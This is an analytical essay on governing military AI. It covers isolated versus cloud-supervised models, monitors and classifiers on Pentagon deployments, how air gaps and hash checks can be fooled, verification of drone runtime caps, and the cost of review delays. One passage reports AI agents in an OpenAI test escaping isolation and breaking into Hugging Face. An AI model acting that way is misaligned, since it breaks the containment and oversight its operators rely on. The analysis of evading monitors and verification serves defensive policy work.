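Isolation protects a model from theft and from tampering by outsiders, including its supplier. It also prevents the supplier from noticing misuse or faults, and it slows corrections. The harm from this delay can be calculated with the formula for runtime caps by replacing the cap length with the time until correction.

Suppose planning software recommends 1,000 targets a day and a newly discovered fault makes one in 200 recommendations wrong. If the supplier can correct the fault within a day, the software makes about 5 more wrong recommendations. If an isolated copy has to wait 30 days for retraining, tests and delivery by disc, it makes about 150.

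If a model has a fault, the supplier can warn the unit by telephone within minutes, before a corrected version arrives, and officers can stop using the software for the affected type of target until then. But somebody has to notice the fault first. A supplier that cannot see how customers use a model has to rely on their reports, and an isolated unit can discover faults only through its own use of the model.

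OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, reached hours after the break with Anthropic, relies more on supervision. According to Tillipman, OpenAI describes the deployment as cloud-only and says it controls access and monitoring through its own "safety stack". It can update the classifiers that screen requests, and staff with security clearances take part. Updating the classifiers can address a new problem quickly without changing the model's weights, but testers would still need to check how each update affects the whole system.

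Tillipman thinks the government accepted the agreement because it lets the Pentagon interpret the limits, which removes the risk that the supplier disables the model during an operation. Technically, however, a supplier that controls access to a cloud service seems to have more power to interrupt it than Anthropic had over Claude. Tillipman also points out that nobody has settled whether the safety stack or the "any lawful use" term prevails if the stack blocks a lawful request.

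The Pentagon's version of Claude had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not read the scores. A military could have its own inspectors review the scores and describe any fault to the supplier without revealing the secret prompts. This would keep the model isolated and recover some of the lost supervision, provided that the inspectors do not report to the officers whose requests they review.

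### Air gaps only for narrowed models

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, written by a former Google DeepMind employee, proposes a stricter division. AI that helps select and attack targets, or that builds profiles of people, would have to run in the supplier's cloud, where the supplier can monitor and suspend it. The supplier could allow air-gapped use only for other purposes, and only after removing the model's general abilities for targeting and profiling.

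Engineers would do this through "unlearning", which is further training that suppresses an ability, and ablation, which disables the parts of the network that support it. Neither method is fully reliable, because a customer who has the weights can sometimes restore a suppressed ability with a little more training. The framework therefore sets an economic standard, that repurposing the model should cost more than it is worth. A logistics model might meet that standard against a small police force, but meeting it against a state at war would be much harder, because a working targeting model may be worth almost any price to that state.

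The proposal would prevent the Pentagon from using escrow for continuity where it has most reason to want it. A sealed copy of a targeting model would be useless if the supplier insisted on running the model in its own cloud. The rule would also bar the howitzer model from running on a loitering munition, even though jamming can cut the munition off from any cloud. These restrictions would not apply to automated defences against incoming weapons, because the framework exempts them from its targeting standard.

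For other tasks, such as scheduling repairs, a model that can do only that task is less dangerous if someone steals it or a government keeps it after a dispute, and testers have fewer abilities to examine. The supplier could keep the full model in its cloud and deposit only the narrow one. An army would then have to decide before a war which tasks were essential, and accept that the stored model could do little else.

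### How attackers cross an air gap

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. It could spread on USB drives and probably reached the plant through contractors who worked on its equipment. Air-gapped escrow also depends on deliveries from outside, because every new version, test record and repair has to cross the gap. Making fewer deliveries reduces the chances of infection but delays corrections.

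Stuxnet also concealed its changes to the industrial controllers' programs by displaying the original code when engineers inspected them. A compromised drone computer could similarly report the approved hash while running a different model. The checking device therefore has to read the stored files itself or rely on a protected chip that the main software cannot change. The chip also has to confirm that the computer loads the same files the chip has just checked.

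Isolation can also fail from the inside. In July 2026, supposedly isolated AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test communicated with one another and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A sealed model cannot do this unless someone runs it, so the danger arises when the custodian runs it to test the deposit. The test computer should be physically separate from the vault, and staff should wipe it afterwards.

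### Replacing the model instead

A military can also protect itself against a supplier's withdrawal by making models easy to swap. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose that the state own the software around the model. That software would send tasks to models from different suppliers, convert their answers into a common format, and keep the limits, logs and human approval outside any supplier's control. The military would also decide when to change versions or return to an old one. They propose testing whether a mission can continue if a supplier changes its policy, withdraws or fails certification. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no trial of the design.

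The Pentagon has moved in this direction. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September 2026 Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He also said that some Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. These are the impressions of an official with a stake in the matter, and neither user preference nor speed measures how often a model proposes the wrong target.

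Exchangeable models give a force access to newer technology than a sealed copy does, but their faults differ from model to model. A 30-minute runtime cap that testers derived from one model's error rate does not carry over to its replacement. Officers who have learned where the old model tends to go wrong may not even notice the change, because a common format puts the new model's answers on the same screen.

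The military could use a sealed copy while it validates the replacement. On September 10, more than six months after Hegseth's decision, Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Maven had moved months earlier. An escrow licence lasting 180 days from the March designation would have expired before the last users switched. A safer licence would end for each task when a replacement is approved, with a final deadline so that the military cannot postpone the switch indefinitely.

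## Showing a rival that the limits are in place

A government can order its own technicians to check that a drone still runs the approved model, and can punish them if they lie. A rival has no such power, so it has to judge from whatever access the owner allows whether a limit exists and will still exist next month. Arms-control specialists call this verification, and unlike validation, it tests whether a state is keeping its commitments.

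### A missile and a timer

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of US and Soviet land-based missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. Fujimoto and Benz recount that the SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. But the two carried different sets of warheads, which emit neutrons, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart with a radiation detector.

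A runtime cap has no physical feature that an inspector can measure. A drone that stops attacking after 30 minutes has the same shape, weight and engine noise as one with no time limit. The difference may be one number in a settings file. The owner can change that number in seconds and update a whole fleet overnight, after inspectors have left. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the software update problem.

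Secrecy is also harder to maintain. Harack's team points out that an enemy can use almost any detail of a weapon's design to defeat it. The time cap is one such detail, because a rival that knows the drones stop after 30 minutes also knows how long to jam them.

Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI has no counterpart to the neutron detector, since experts have no accepted way to show in advance that a model will not cause harm. That is a fair account of a model's judgement, but a timer is much simpler. If the timer sits in a permission checker outside the model, inspectors need to understand only a short program and some wiring, not the neural network.

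Verification of these limits does not have to provide perfect certainty. The US arms negotiator Paul Nitze considered verification effective if it revealed a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater its benefit. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, adopts this test and adds that even weaker checks can discourage cheating because the cheater can't be sure of escaping notice.

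### Four ways to check

| Method | What the inspector sees | What stays secret | Cheating that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open part of the weapon | The release mechanism, its checker and the source of its commands | Sensors, navigation, the targeting model | Changing the weapon after the visit; hiding other weapons |
| Hardware that reports settings | A signed statement of the cap and the model's hash | The model and the mission | Swapping the chip; ceasing to report |
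| Hashed data-centre records | Hashes, then a verdict on a random sample | Prompts, weights, target lists | Using computers outside the monitored site |
| Shared model deposit | Results of agreed tests | The model's weights; the other side's test images | Fielding a different model |

Mittelsteadt would divide a weapon into "verification zones", which inspectors may open, and "quarantine zones", which they may not. Inspectors would assume that any quarantine zone may contain AI, then trace the commands that reach the weapon's release mechanism. If a command can come from a quarantine zone, they cannot rule out that AI sent it. To make this tracing manageable, all commands would pass through a checkpoint with code short enough for an inspector to read. The checkpoint could accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but refuse a firing order from it.

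Mittelsteadt designed the method to show that a person approves each use of force, but adding a timer to the checkpoint would adapt it to a runtime cap. The method is poorly suited to existing weapons because their subsystems are closely interconnected, so armies would have to build the zones into new designs, which would take years.

Inspectors could keep a hash of the checkpoint's code after one visit and compare it with a new hash at the next. Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor that measures the faint radio emissions of the drone's electronics and raises an alarm if the pattern changes. In DARPA-funded research, a similar technique detected more than 99 percent of malware. The technique looks less promising for a time cap, because changing the limit from 30 minutes to 3,000 leaves the program running almost the same instructions, so the emissions might barely change. A nearby radar or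 jammer could also set off false alarms.

In the second method, the drone would report its own settings. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant processor attached to an AI chip. The processor could sign a statement that the drone has a 30-minute cap and a particular model, without revealing the model. A stricter version would also prevent the chip from breaking the rule. Civilian satellite-navigation receivers are a modest precedent because they have to shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide missiles.

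The owner can stop reporting at any moment under the reporting version, and might replace the chip when war begins under the stricter one. Aarne and Petrie list replacement among the open questions for an idea they call "quite speculative". Rivals would also have to trust the processor. One proposal is for each side to supply a processor and for the device to lock if their outputs differ. That may be tolerable in a data centre, but few armies would accept a component from their enemy that could disable their weapons.

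The third method is possible because decision-support software usually runs in a building. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes attaching devices to a data centre's cables to hash all the data that passes through them. The rival receives only the hashes. Later it picks some at random, and the owner has to bring the matching data into an air-gapped room on its premises. There, a computer from each side reruns the work and checks whether the work followed the rules. A result leaves the room only if both computers agree.

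Each side uses its own computers because neither can prove that a complex chip has not been tampered with. Researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The only parts both sides would need to inspect are simple ones, such as the glass splitters that copy the light in a cable.

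Cankaya's design relies on deterrence:

*cheating does not pay if: chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain*

If the rival checks a random one in 1,000 jobs, it has a 95 percent chance of checking at least one of 3,000 forbidden jobs, but only a 0.1 percent chance of checking a forbidden job that is run once. The method therefore suits rules that a cheater would have to break repeatedly, and is much weaker against one unreviewed target list on the first night of a war. A mismatch may also be an accident, such as a stray particle flipping a bit in memory, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on how to tell a fault from a violation.

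The fourth method extends the sealed deposit from a domestic safeguard to one that rivals share. Harack's team proposes a data centre in a neutral country. Nothing could enter or leave the centre unless both states agreed, and either state could wipe the machines if it feared a raid. State A would deposit its targeting model, and State B would test it with images that A never sees. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify three difficulties with such tests: protecting both sides from theft, measuring something useful, and confirming that the tested model is the one in use. The last is hardest for weapons, because B would have to compare the deposit's hash with the files on A's drones.

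Test results can also be dangerous to share. If B submits pictures of trucks under different camouflage nets, it learns which net fools A's model. Reporting only a single pass or fail for a large, agreed set of images would reveal less, though B would also learn less about the model's safety. The deposit is no evidence of a runtime cap unless it includes the permission checker and its settings.

### Thirty minutes, step by step

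Suppose State A keeps 2,000 armed drones near its border with State B and promises that none will begin an attack more than 30 minutes after its last renewal. A gives B the drones' serial numbers, and the two states agree on what counts as a renewal.

B's inspectors first examine the design. They follow the wires from the release mechanism to the permission checker, confirm that no other wire reaches the release mechanism, read the checker's code and record its hash. They do not examine the inside of the camera, the navigation system or the targeting model.

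They then choose 60 drones at random. With each drone's warhead removed, A's crew sends it a single renewal. An attack request 29 minutes later should succeed, and one at 31 minutes should fail. The inspectors also try to defeat the timer by restarting the drone after 20 minutes, replaying an old renewal and feeding it a false satellite time.

If A has secretly disabled the timer on 100 of the 2,000 drones, a sample of 60 has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If A has altered only 20, the chance falls to about 46 percent, and B would have to test 300 drones to raise it to 96 percent. B cannot detect drones that A left off the list by sampling from it.

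Once the inspectors leave, A can remove the limit from every drone by the next morning if it is an ordinary setting. If the timer is a separate chip under a seal, someone has to open each drone. At 20 minutes per drone, 50 technicians could convert all 2,000 in about 13 hours. The sealed chip makes removal slower and easier to notice, but it would meet Nitze's test only if B could return at very short notice or respond within a day.

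B also cannot tell from the drone whether a person sent the renewal. Harack's team notes that a remote automated system could supply the commands that a weapon cannot give itself, and a program that sends a renewal every 29 minutes would pass every test described so far. Each renewal could carry an officer's digital signature, and B could receive hashes of the log. If all 2,000 drones flew at once, they would need 4,000 renewals an hour. Reviewing each one for two minutes would occupy about 133 officers. If only ten officers hold signing keys, B can reasonably conclude that they are not reviewing the renewals.

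Once fighting starts, B can test the cap in a way its inspectors could not. If B jams the drones' link for 40 minutes and they still begin new attacks, either the cap is no longer in place or the jamming failed. Wreckage may also show which software a drone carried. B gets this evidence only after A has benefited from cheating, but the prospect of it could still deter A if the response would be severe.

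A might refuse the whole arrangement because it tells B how long to jam. One compromise is for A to promise a maximum of 60 minutes and keep the real setting secret. Inspectors would then test the drones only after 61 minutes, so B could not tell whether the drones stop after 60 minutes or after 20.

### Data centres before drones

Harack and colleagues find that states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of such effort, mainly for political reasons. Unlike a data centre, which stays in one place and has room for monitoring equipment, a weapon moves and has little power to spare, and its owner badly wants to keep it from a rival's engineers.

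*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent layers of checks, from security features in chips to interviews with staff. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attack. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If A had 50 technicians disable the timers on 2,000 drones, it would have to worry that any one of them might talk.

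RAND's study covers work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, such as training a frontier model. Proposing 1,000 targets a day takes far less computing power, and an army could do it on a few servers in an unmonitored basement. The encouraging finding about data centres therefore applies better to developing large models than to limiting targeting software.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology, as it does in the drone example. Inspectors can get that access only if governments agree to it.

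### Who inspects

Past treaties offer two main models for inspection. Under the INF Treaty, the parties inspected each other. Thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses international civil servants as inspectors.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University. Bilateral treaties used inspectors from the other party 95 percent of the time and inspectors from an institution 5 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47 percent of the time. Institutional inspectors were eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring.

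These figures show what states agreed to, but not how often inspectors caught violations. They suggest that A and B would probably inspect each other's drones, while a treaty among dozens of countries would need its own staff. Andersson Sundén's team proposes a new organisation that would monitor computing continuously and send inspectors when something looked wrong, without waiting for a government to make an accusation. Governments have tended not to challenge violators with powerful patrons. Automatic triggers for inspections would be hard to design for drones, because drones don't put a recognisable load on the power grid.

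Staffing inspections may also be difficult, because international inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies earn $500,000 or more. But an inspector does not need to be a frontier AI researcher to read a short timer program, so a narrow rule would be easier to staff than a broad one.

### Would a rival sign and cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an agreement in order to break it. American law would bind the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party could ignore the rules at home. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from anything that slowed its competitors. They add that inspectors cannot see whether the same model is being used to draft a legal brief or plan a cyberattack. They propose denying China advanced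 chips and other inputs instead, which would not require its agreement.

They claim that Beijing intends to cheat but give no evidence of a plan. A prudent government would still assume that a rival might cheat. Their other points apply better to limits on AI development than to a runtime cap. A 30-minute timer does not slow anyone's research, and an inspector can test it because it has only one purpose. The United States could not learn whether Chinese drones have a cap by denying chips to China.

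Their example of the Treaty of Versailles is harder to answer. Other countries knew Germany was violating the treaty and did nothing effective, so better inspections would not have helped. Any agreement on caps would need a response that both sides expect if one breaks it, such as letting the other lift its own cap.

Some arms control agreements have lasted without formal inspections. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the bans on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines require none, and that several Cold War treaties relied on each side's own intelligence. They also find that complete bans hold up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, and that states most readily give up weapons of little military value. Both findings suggest that a cap on useful drones would be hard to maintain.

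Lamberth and Scharre also cite a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Accidents can start this process. Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities early in the Second World War, until German bombers strayed off course and hit central London in August 1940. A drone that attacks after 45 minutes because its clock is faulty could end an agreement on caps in the same way, unless its owner can quickly show what went wrong, which hashed logs would help it do.

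A state can also disclose its limits without waiting for a treaty. It could publish its maximum time cap, explain what its drones do when the cap expires and invite foreign observers to a test. A rival might doubt some of these claims, but it could compare them with wreckage and intercepted signals, and a false claim could embarrass the government that made it. Disclosure would probably help most with peacetime patrols, where both sides want to avoid an accidental clash and have little to gain from cheating.

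More monitoring does not always make agreement easier. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), published in War on the Rocks, describes a loop in which fear of espionage leads states to restrict inspections, the restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. AI can make this worse, because a rival can store harmless-looking data and extract secrets from it years later with better software.

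How much checking is enough is a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. No seismologist had calculated either number. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. A and B could reach the same deadlock over whether to test 60 drones or 300.

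### Washington and Beijing

Nuclear weapons are the area where the United States and China have come closest to a shared limit on military AI. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no means of verification and did not cover conventional weapons.

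Since then, the two governments have described AI mainly as a field of competition or general cooperation. In July 2025, the Trump administration published a plan to win the AI race. Days later, China released a plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see that proposal as an attempt to write the rules in China's favour. Neither plan includes a way to inspect the other side's weapons.

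China has told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that it favours banning "unacceptable" systems, but it defines them narrowly. To qualify, a system must, among other things, be impossible to stop once activated. A drone with any working timer would fall outside that definition, so China could support such a ban without accepting a specific time cap. The United States still opposes a binding treaty.

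Daley, writing in August 2026, still had to assume that both governments would value some limited mutual monitoring. Under the agreement Daley outlines, they would declare large training runs, which would reveal nothing about drones. Daley's other suggestion, that technical experts test verification methods together before their governments negotiate, would be easier to apply to weapons. Seismologists did this for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. American and Chinese engineers could begin with a timer on a commercial drone, which would expose no military secrets, and see how long each team needs to defeat the other's design.

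## What delay costs in combat

A force may lose lives or territory if a limit makes it act too late, even if a rival can verify that limit. A ten-second delay can be enough to lose a ship under missile attack, but make no difference to a strike on a bridge.

### The seconds in a missile defence

A crew under missile attack has to fire early enough for its interceptor to meet the missile at a safe distance. The time left for a person to review the decision is:

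*review time = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ missile speed − processing time − interceptor flight time*

Suppose a missile flies at 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, and the crew has to destroy it at least 2 kilometres away. The software needs 4 seconds to track and classify the missile, and the interceptor needs 2 seconds to reach it. If the radar detects the missile at 14 kilometres, it will cross the 2-kilometre line in about 17 seconds, which leaves the crew about 11 seconds for review. If the radar detects it at 8 kilometres, the crew has under 3 seconds. These figures are illustrative, because militaries keep most of the real ones secret.

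| Missile speed | Review time, detected at 8 km | Detected at 14 km | Detected at 30 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 14 seconds | 34 seconds | 87 seconds |
| 700 m/s | 2.6 seconds | 11 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 1,500 m/s | None | 2 seconds | 13 seconds |

At 700 metres a second, each second of review requires another 700 metres of detection range. ARI's five-second window would require detection at 9.7 kilometres if it did not exempt such weapons.

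Detection range often depends on the radar's height, because a missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon until late. A radar 16 metres above the water can see a missile flying at 4 metres from about 25 kilometres away, which gives the crew 26 seconds for review. A radar on an aircraft at 1,000 metres can see the same missile from about 138 kilometres, which gives them more than three minutes. A navy can therefore gain review time by using an airborne radar, as long as its link to the ship works.

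Delay can also increase the risk to the ship while there is still time to fire. Suppose each interceptor has an independent 80 percent chance of hitting, and a crew that fires early can check the result and fire again, which takes another 4 seconds. With detection at 14 kilometres, any decision within 7 seconds leaves time for two shots, and the missile gets through 4 percent of the time. A decision between 7 and 11 seconds leaves time for only one, and the missile gets through 20 percent of the time, five times as often.

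### When a delay is worth accepting

A delay is worth accepting if the errors it catches would do more harm, on average, than acting later:

*chance of error × chance that review catches it × harm from the error > expected loss from acting later*

If reviewers approve everything, the left side is zero and any delay is a pure loss. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes this argument about officers who sign off on targets they have no time to check. It recommends either narrowing the system's task enough for people to review it properly, or admitting that the system is autonomous and designing controls for that. The right side of the inequality should also include valid targets that a cautious reviewer wrongly rejects.

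Suppose a missile hit would kill 50 of the ship's crew, but the radar track might be an airliner. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Assume that four more seconds of review would catch half of such mistakes but leave the crew no time for a second shot. If the track is a real missile, the delay raises the chance of a hit by 16 percentage points, which adds 8 expected deaths.

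In a war zone where one alarm in 1,000 is false, the extra review saves about 0.15 lives per alarm and loses about 8. Near a busy air route in peacetime, where nine alarms in ten may be false, it saves about 130 lives per alarm and loses 0.8. The lives saved and lost are equal when about 5 percent of alarms are false. For a commander who gives sailors' lives double weight, the break-even rate is about 10 percent. The same weapon could reasonably have a compulsory review in peacetime and an automatic mode in a war zone closed to airliners.

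### Actions that nobody can undo

A planned strike usually allows far more time, and a fixed target such as a bridge or a depot will still be there after a check. Suppose 1 percent of the targets on a list of 1,000 fixed targets are wrong, each wrong strike kills 20 civilians, and a ten-minute check of each target catches half of the mistakes. Checking the whole list would take about 167 hours of staff work and save an expected 100 lives.

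Suppose a mobile launcher has a 10 percent chance of leaving during a ten-minute check, and would later kill five people on average if it did. The delay then adds 0.5 expected deaths, while the check prevents only 0.1 if the chance of an error is the same as for the fixed targets. In that case, the commander should shorten the check or keep a drone over the launcher while someone completes it.

Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) discusses a possible error at a fixed site, an explosion at a school in Minab, southern Iran, that killed at least 165 people on February 28, 2026. The Associated Press reported that US strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard facility may have hit the school. No independent investigators had reached the site, and no public evidence shows that AI played a part. *Drawing the Line* lists outdated databases and weak verification among the typical risks of generating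 targets quickly. If an old record caused this strike, a few minutes spent checking recent images might have revealed the school, and the facility would probably not have moved in that time.

Cyber defence is different because defenders can often reverse a mistake and attackers are getting much faster. The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall below an hour by the end of 2026 and below a minute by 2028.

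A malicious program that starts on one computer and doubles the number of infected computers every minute would infect 1,024 during a ten-minute review. Software that immediately disconnects the first computer would prevent this, and a technician can reconnect it if the alarm was false. Even with nine false alarms for every real one, stopping an attack means that ten people lose an hour's work, and the network stays up. It is therefore sensible to act first and review afterwards.

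An action that is easy to reverse can still have permanent consequences. A technician can reconnect an air-defence radar with one command, but cannot undo a missile strike that happened while the radar was off. An automated counterattack may also disable a hospital whose computers the attacker had hijacked. Rules for cyber defence should therefore depend on what each computer does.

| Action | Cost of waiting ten minutes | Can anyone undo a mistake? | When to review |
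|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect an office computer | The attack spreads | Yes, within the hour | Afterwards |
| Disconnect an air-defence radar | The attack spreads | Not if a raid arrives meanwhile | Before |
| Strike a fixed depot | Usually very little | No | Before |
| Strike a launcher about to fire | It may fire or leave | No | Before, in whatever time is left |
| Intercept a fast missile | The ship may be hit | No | When setting the rules for automatic fire, plus any spare seconds |

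### Restraint when the rival may not follow

Limits are harder to accept when the opponent can choose its own speed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre recalls Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors built "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster.

How much delay hurts a military depends on how bad its faster decisions would be. Suppose State A reviews its strikes and attacks 10 targets an hour, 9 of them valid. State B skips the review and attacks 20 an hour, 8 of them valid. B destroys fewer valid targets an hour and runs out of munitions sooner. With 100 munitions each, A destroys 90 valid targets and B destroys 40. If B's software improves until 16 of its 20 targets are valid, A has a strong reason to speed up. B also has an advantage in any duel that the first shot decides, such as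 when two artillery batteries find each other at the same moment.

Both states might still prefer that neither rushes, because that would lower the risk of accidents and of a flash war. The table ranks the outcomes for A from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), and B's ranking is the same with the roles swapped.

| | B restrains itself | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| A goes fast | 3 | 2 |

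If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 4*q* from restraint and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from speed, so restraint is the better choice only if *q* is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both states have a reason to accept inspections, because more trust can make restraint the better choice. More trust would not help in the prisoner's dilemma that Brown, Gould and Hamilton describe, where A would gain by going fast even against a restrained rival.

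Trust is hard to build when the restraint is in software. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, discuss a state that threatens to retaliate automatically but cannot prove that it has given up the choice. They compare it to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window for the other driver to see. A promise to hold back is just as hard to prove. They also expect countries to accept riskier automation if they doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Such countries would need much more assurance before they agreed to slow down.

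The less a limit weakens A in combat, the less A needs to trust B. If A gets 1 instead of 0 when it alone restrains itself, the threshold for *q* falls from two-thirds to one-half. If it gets more than 2, A should restrain itself whatever B does. This happens when a limit prevents more harm from A's own mistakes than it causes by slowing A against a fast enemy. Checks on fixed targets and tests that stop A's weapons from firing on its own troops can meet this condition, but a compulsory pause in missile defence usually cannot.

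### Washington's case for speed

Secretary Hegseth argues for speed most directly in the Department of War's January 2026 strategy. He describes military AI as a race and tells the department to treat slowness as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not always do what its users intend. He wants the department to manage cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables", and he orders monthly reports on deployment speed and operational cycle time for seven leading projects. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for work from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks.

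The strategy's best argument is that units using a system early can report problems within days, and developers can then update it faster than an enemy adapts. A force that waits for a nearly perfect system misses that experience. Steckler (2026) supports part of this case in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, arguing that using autonomous drones to full effect would require changes to doctrine, training and supply that take years, and that a war with China might leave no time for them.

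Hegseth compares two risks without estimating either. He orders measurements of speed, use and mission impact, but none specifically of how often a system proposes the wrong target. Much of his argument concerns how quickly the department fields software, which is separate from how quickly the software acts. A model fielded within 30 days can still wait for an officer's approval, and a ship's gun that took ten years to develop may fire without approval. His case for early fielding is therefore a stronger objection to slow validation than to a decision window.

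Burak Oktenli argues in a Modern War Institute article that safeguards help a force move faster. He calls assurance "the precondition for using speed where the stakes are highest", because commanders will not send forward a system whose actions they cannot limit. Steckler similarly expects trust to determine how widely forces use AI, and recommends modernising tests instead of eliminating them.

A simple calculation shows when Oktenli is right. Suppose testing delays a drone by 60 days, and a serious accident would ground the whole fleet for 180. If an untested drone has a 50 percent chance of such an accident, the force loses an expected 90 days. If testing cuts the chance to 10 percent, the expected loss is 78 days, including the 60 spent on tests. Testing therefore makes the drone available for longer overall if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 33 percentage points (60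 days divided by 180). Accidents have slowed real weapons down, as when Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby after the 2003 shootdowns. But if a war has already begun and the next 60 days may decide it, those days are worth more than later ones, which favours fielding the drone sooner.

### Chinese writing on machine-speed war

Chinese officers also argue for speed, and many share the worries of their American counterparts. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reviewed about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 in PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), of which 132 discussed military AI. Many argued that AI would help commanders decide faster and so seize the initiative, and some expected it to dominate battlefield decisions eventually. Others warned that military operations could outpace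 political leaders and escalate a war by accident.

Сизов (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, reports on an article by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wants algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, so that the PLA can stay ahead of its opponent.

Rong and Hu (2025), in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, are more cautious. Both work at China's National Defense University, and Hu designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They ask whether commanders should give artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human intelligence, the authority to fire. Refusing would sharply reduce AGI's value as a deterrent, but agreeing would let machines decide who lives and dies. They also expect AGI to favour the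 attacker so strongly that striking first becomes the best defence, which would make war more likely. They conclude that AI must remain under human control.

Most Chinese writers seem to agree that people will stay in charge. CNA, a US research organisation, found in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* that many consider humans the decisive factor in war, partly because of Marxist and Maoist teaching. Only a minority expect the speed and complexity of future wars to exclude people completely. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) doubts that the PLA can keep its promise not to replace commanders with AI. In July 2026, President Xi called for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026) opens with a remark by Friedrich Engels that new military technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against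 their commanders' will.

These articles show what Chinese officers are allowed to argue in public, but little about what their weapons are allowed to do. They also show that each country treats the other's speed as a reason to hurry. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that PLA Daily called the US-Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point" for AI in war and urged faster adoption. Hegseth's strategy likewise refers to a race against adversaries.

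A delay that seems prudent to US officials could seem dangerous to Chinese officials. According to Horowitz and colleagues, US officials worry most about a false warning of nuclear attack, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real one, because they fear a surprise strike on their nuclear forces.

### Using automation to gain time

Automation can also give people longer to think. In the missile example, software that classifies a track in one second instead of four gives the crew three more seconds to review it. With detection at 8 kilometres, their review time rises from 2.6 seconds to 5.6.

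Horowitz and colleagues apply this reasoning to nuclear weapons. Processing warnings and transmitting orders faster would let leaders spend more of the available minutes on the decision. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Both could reportedly restore the old targets in about ten seconds, which probably made the change easier to accept.

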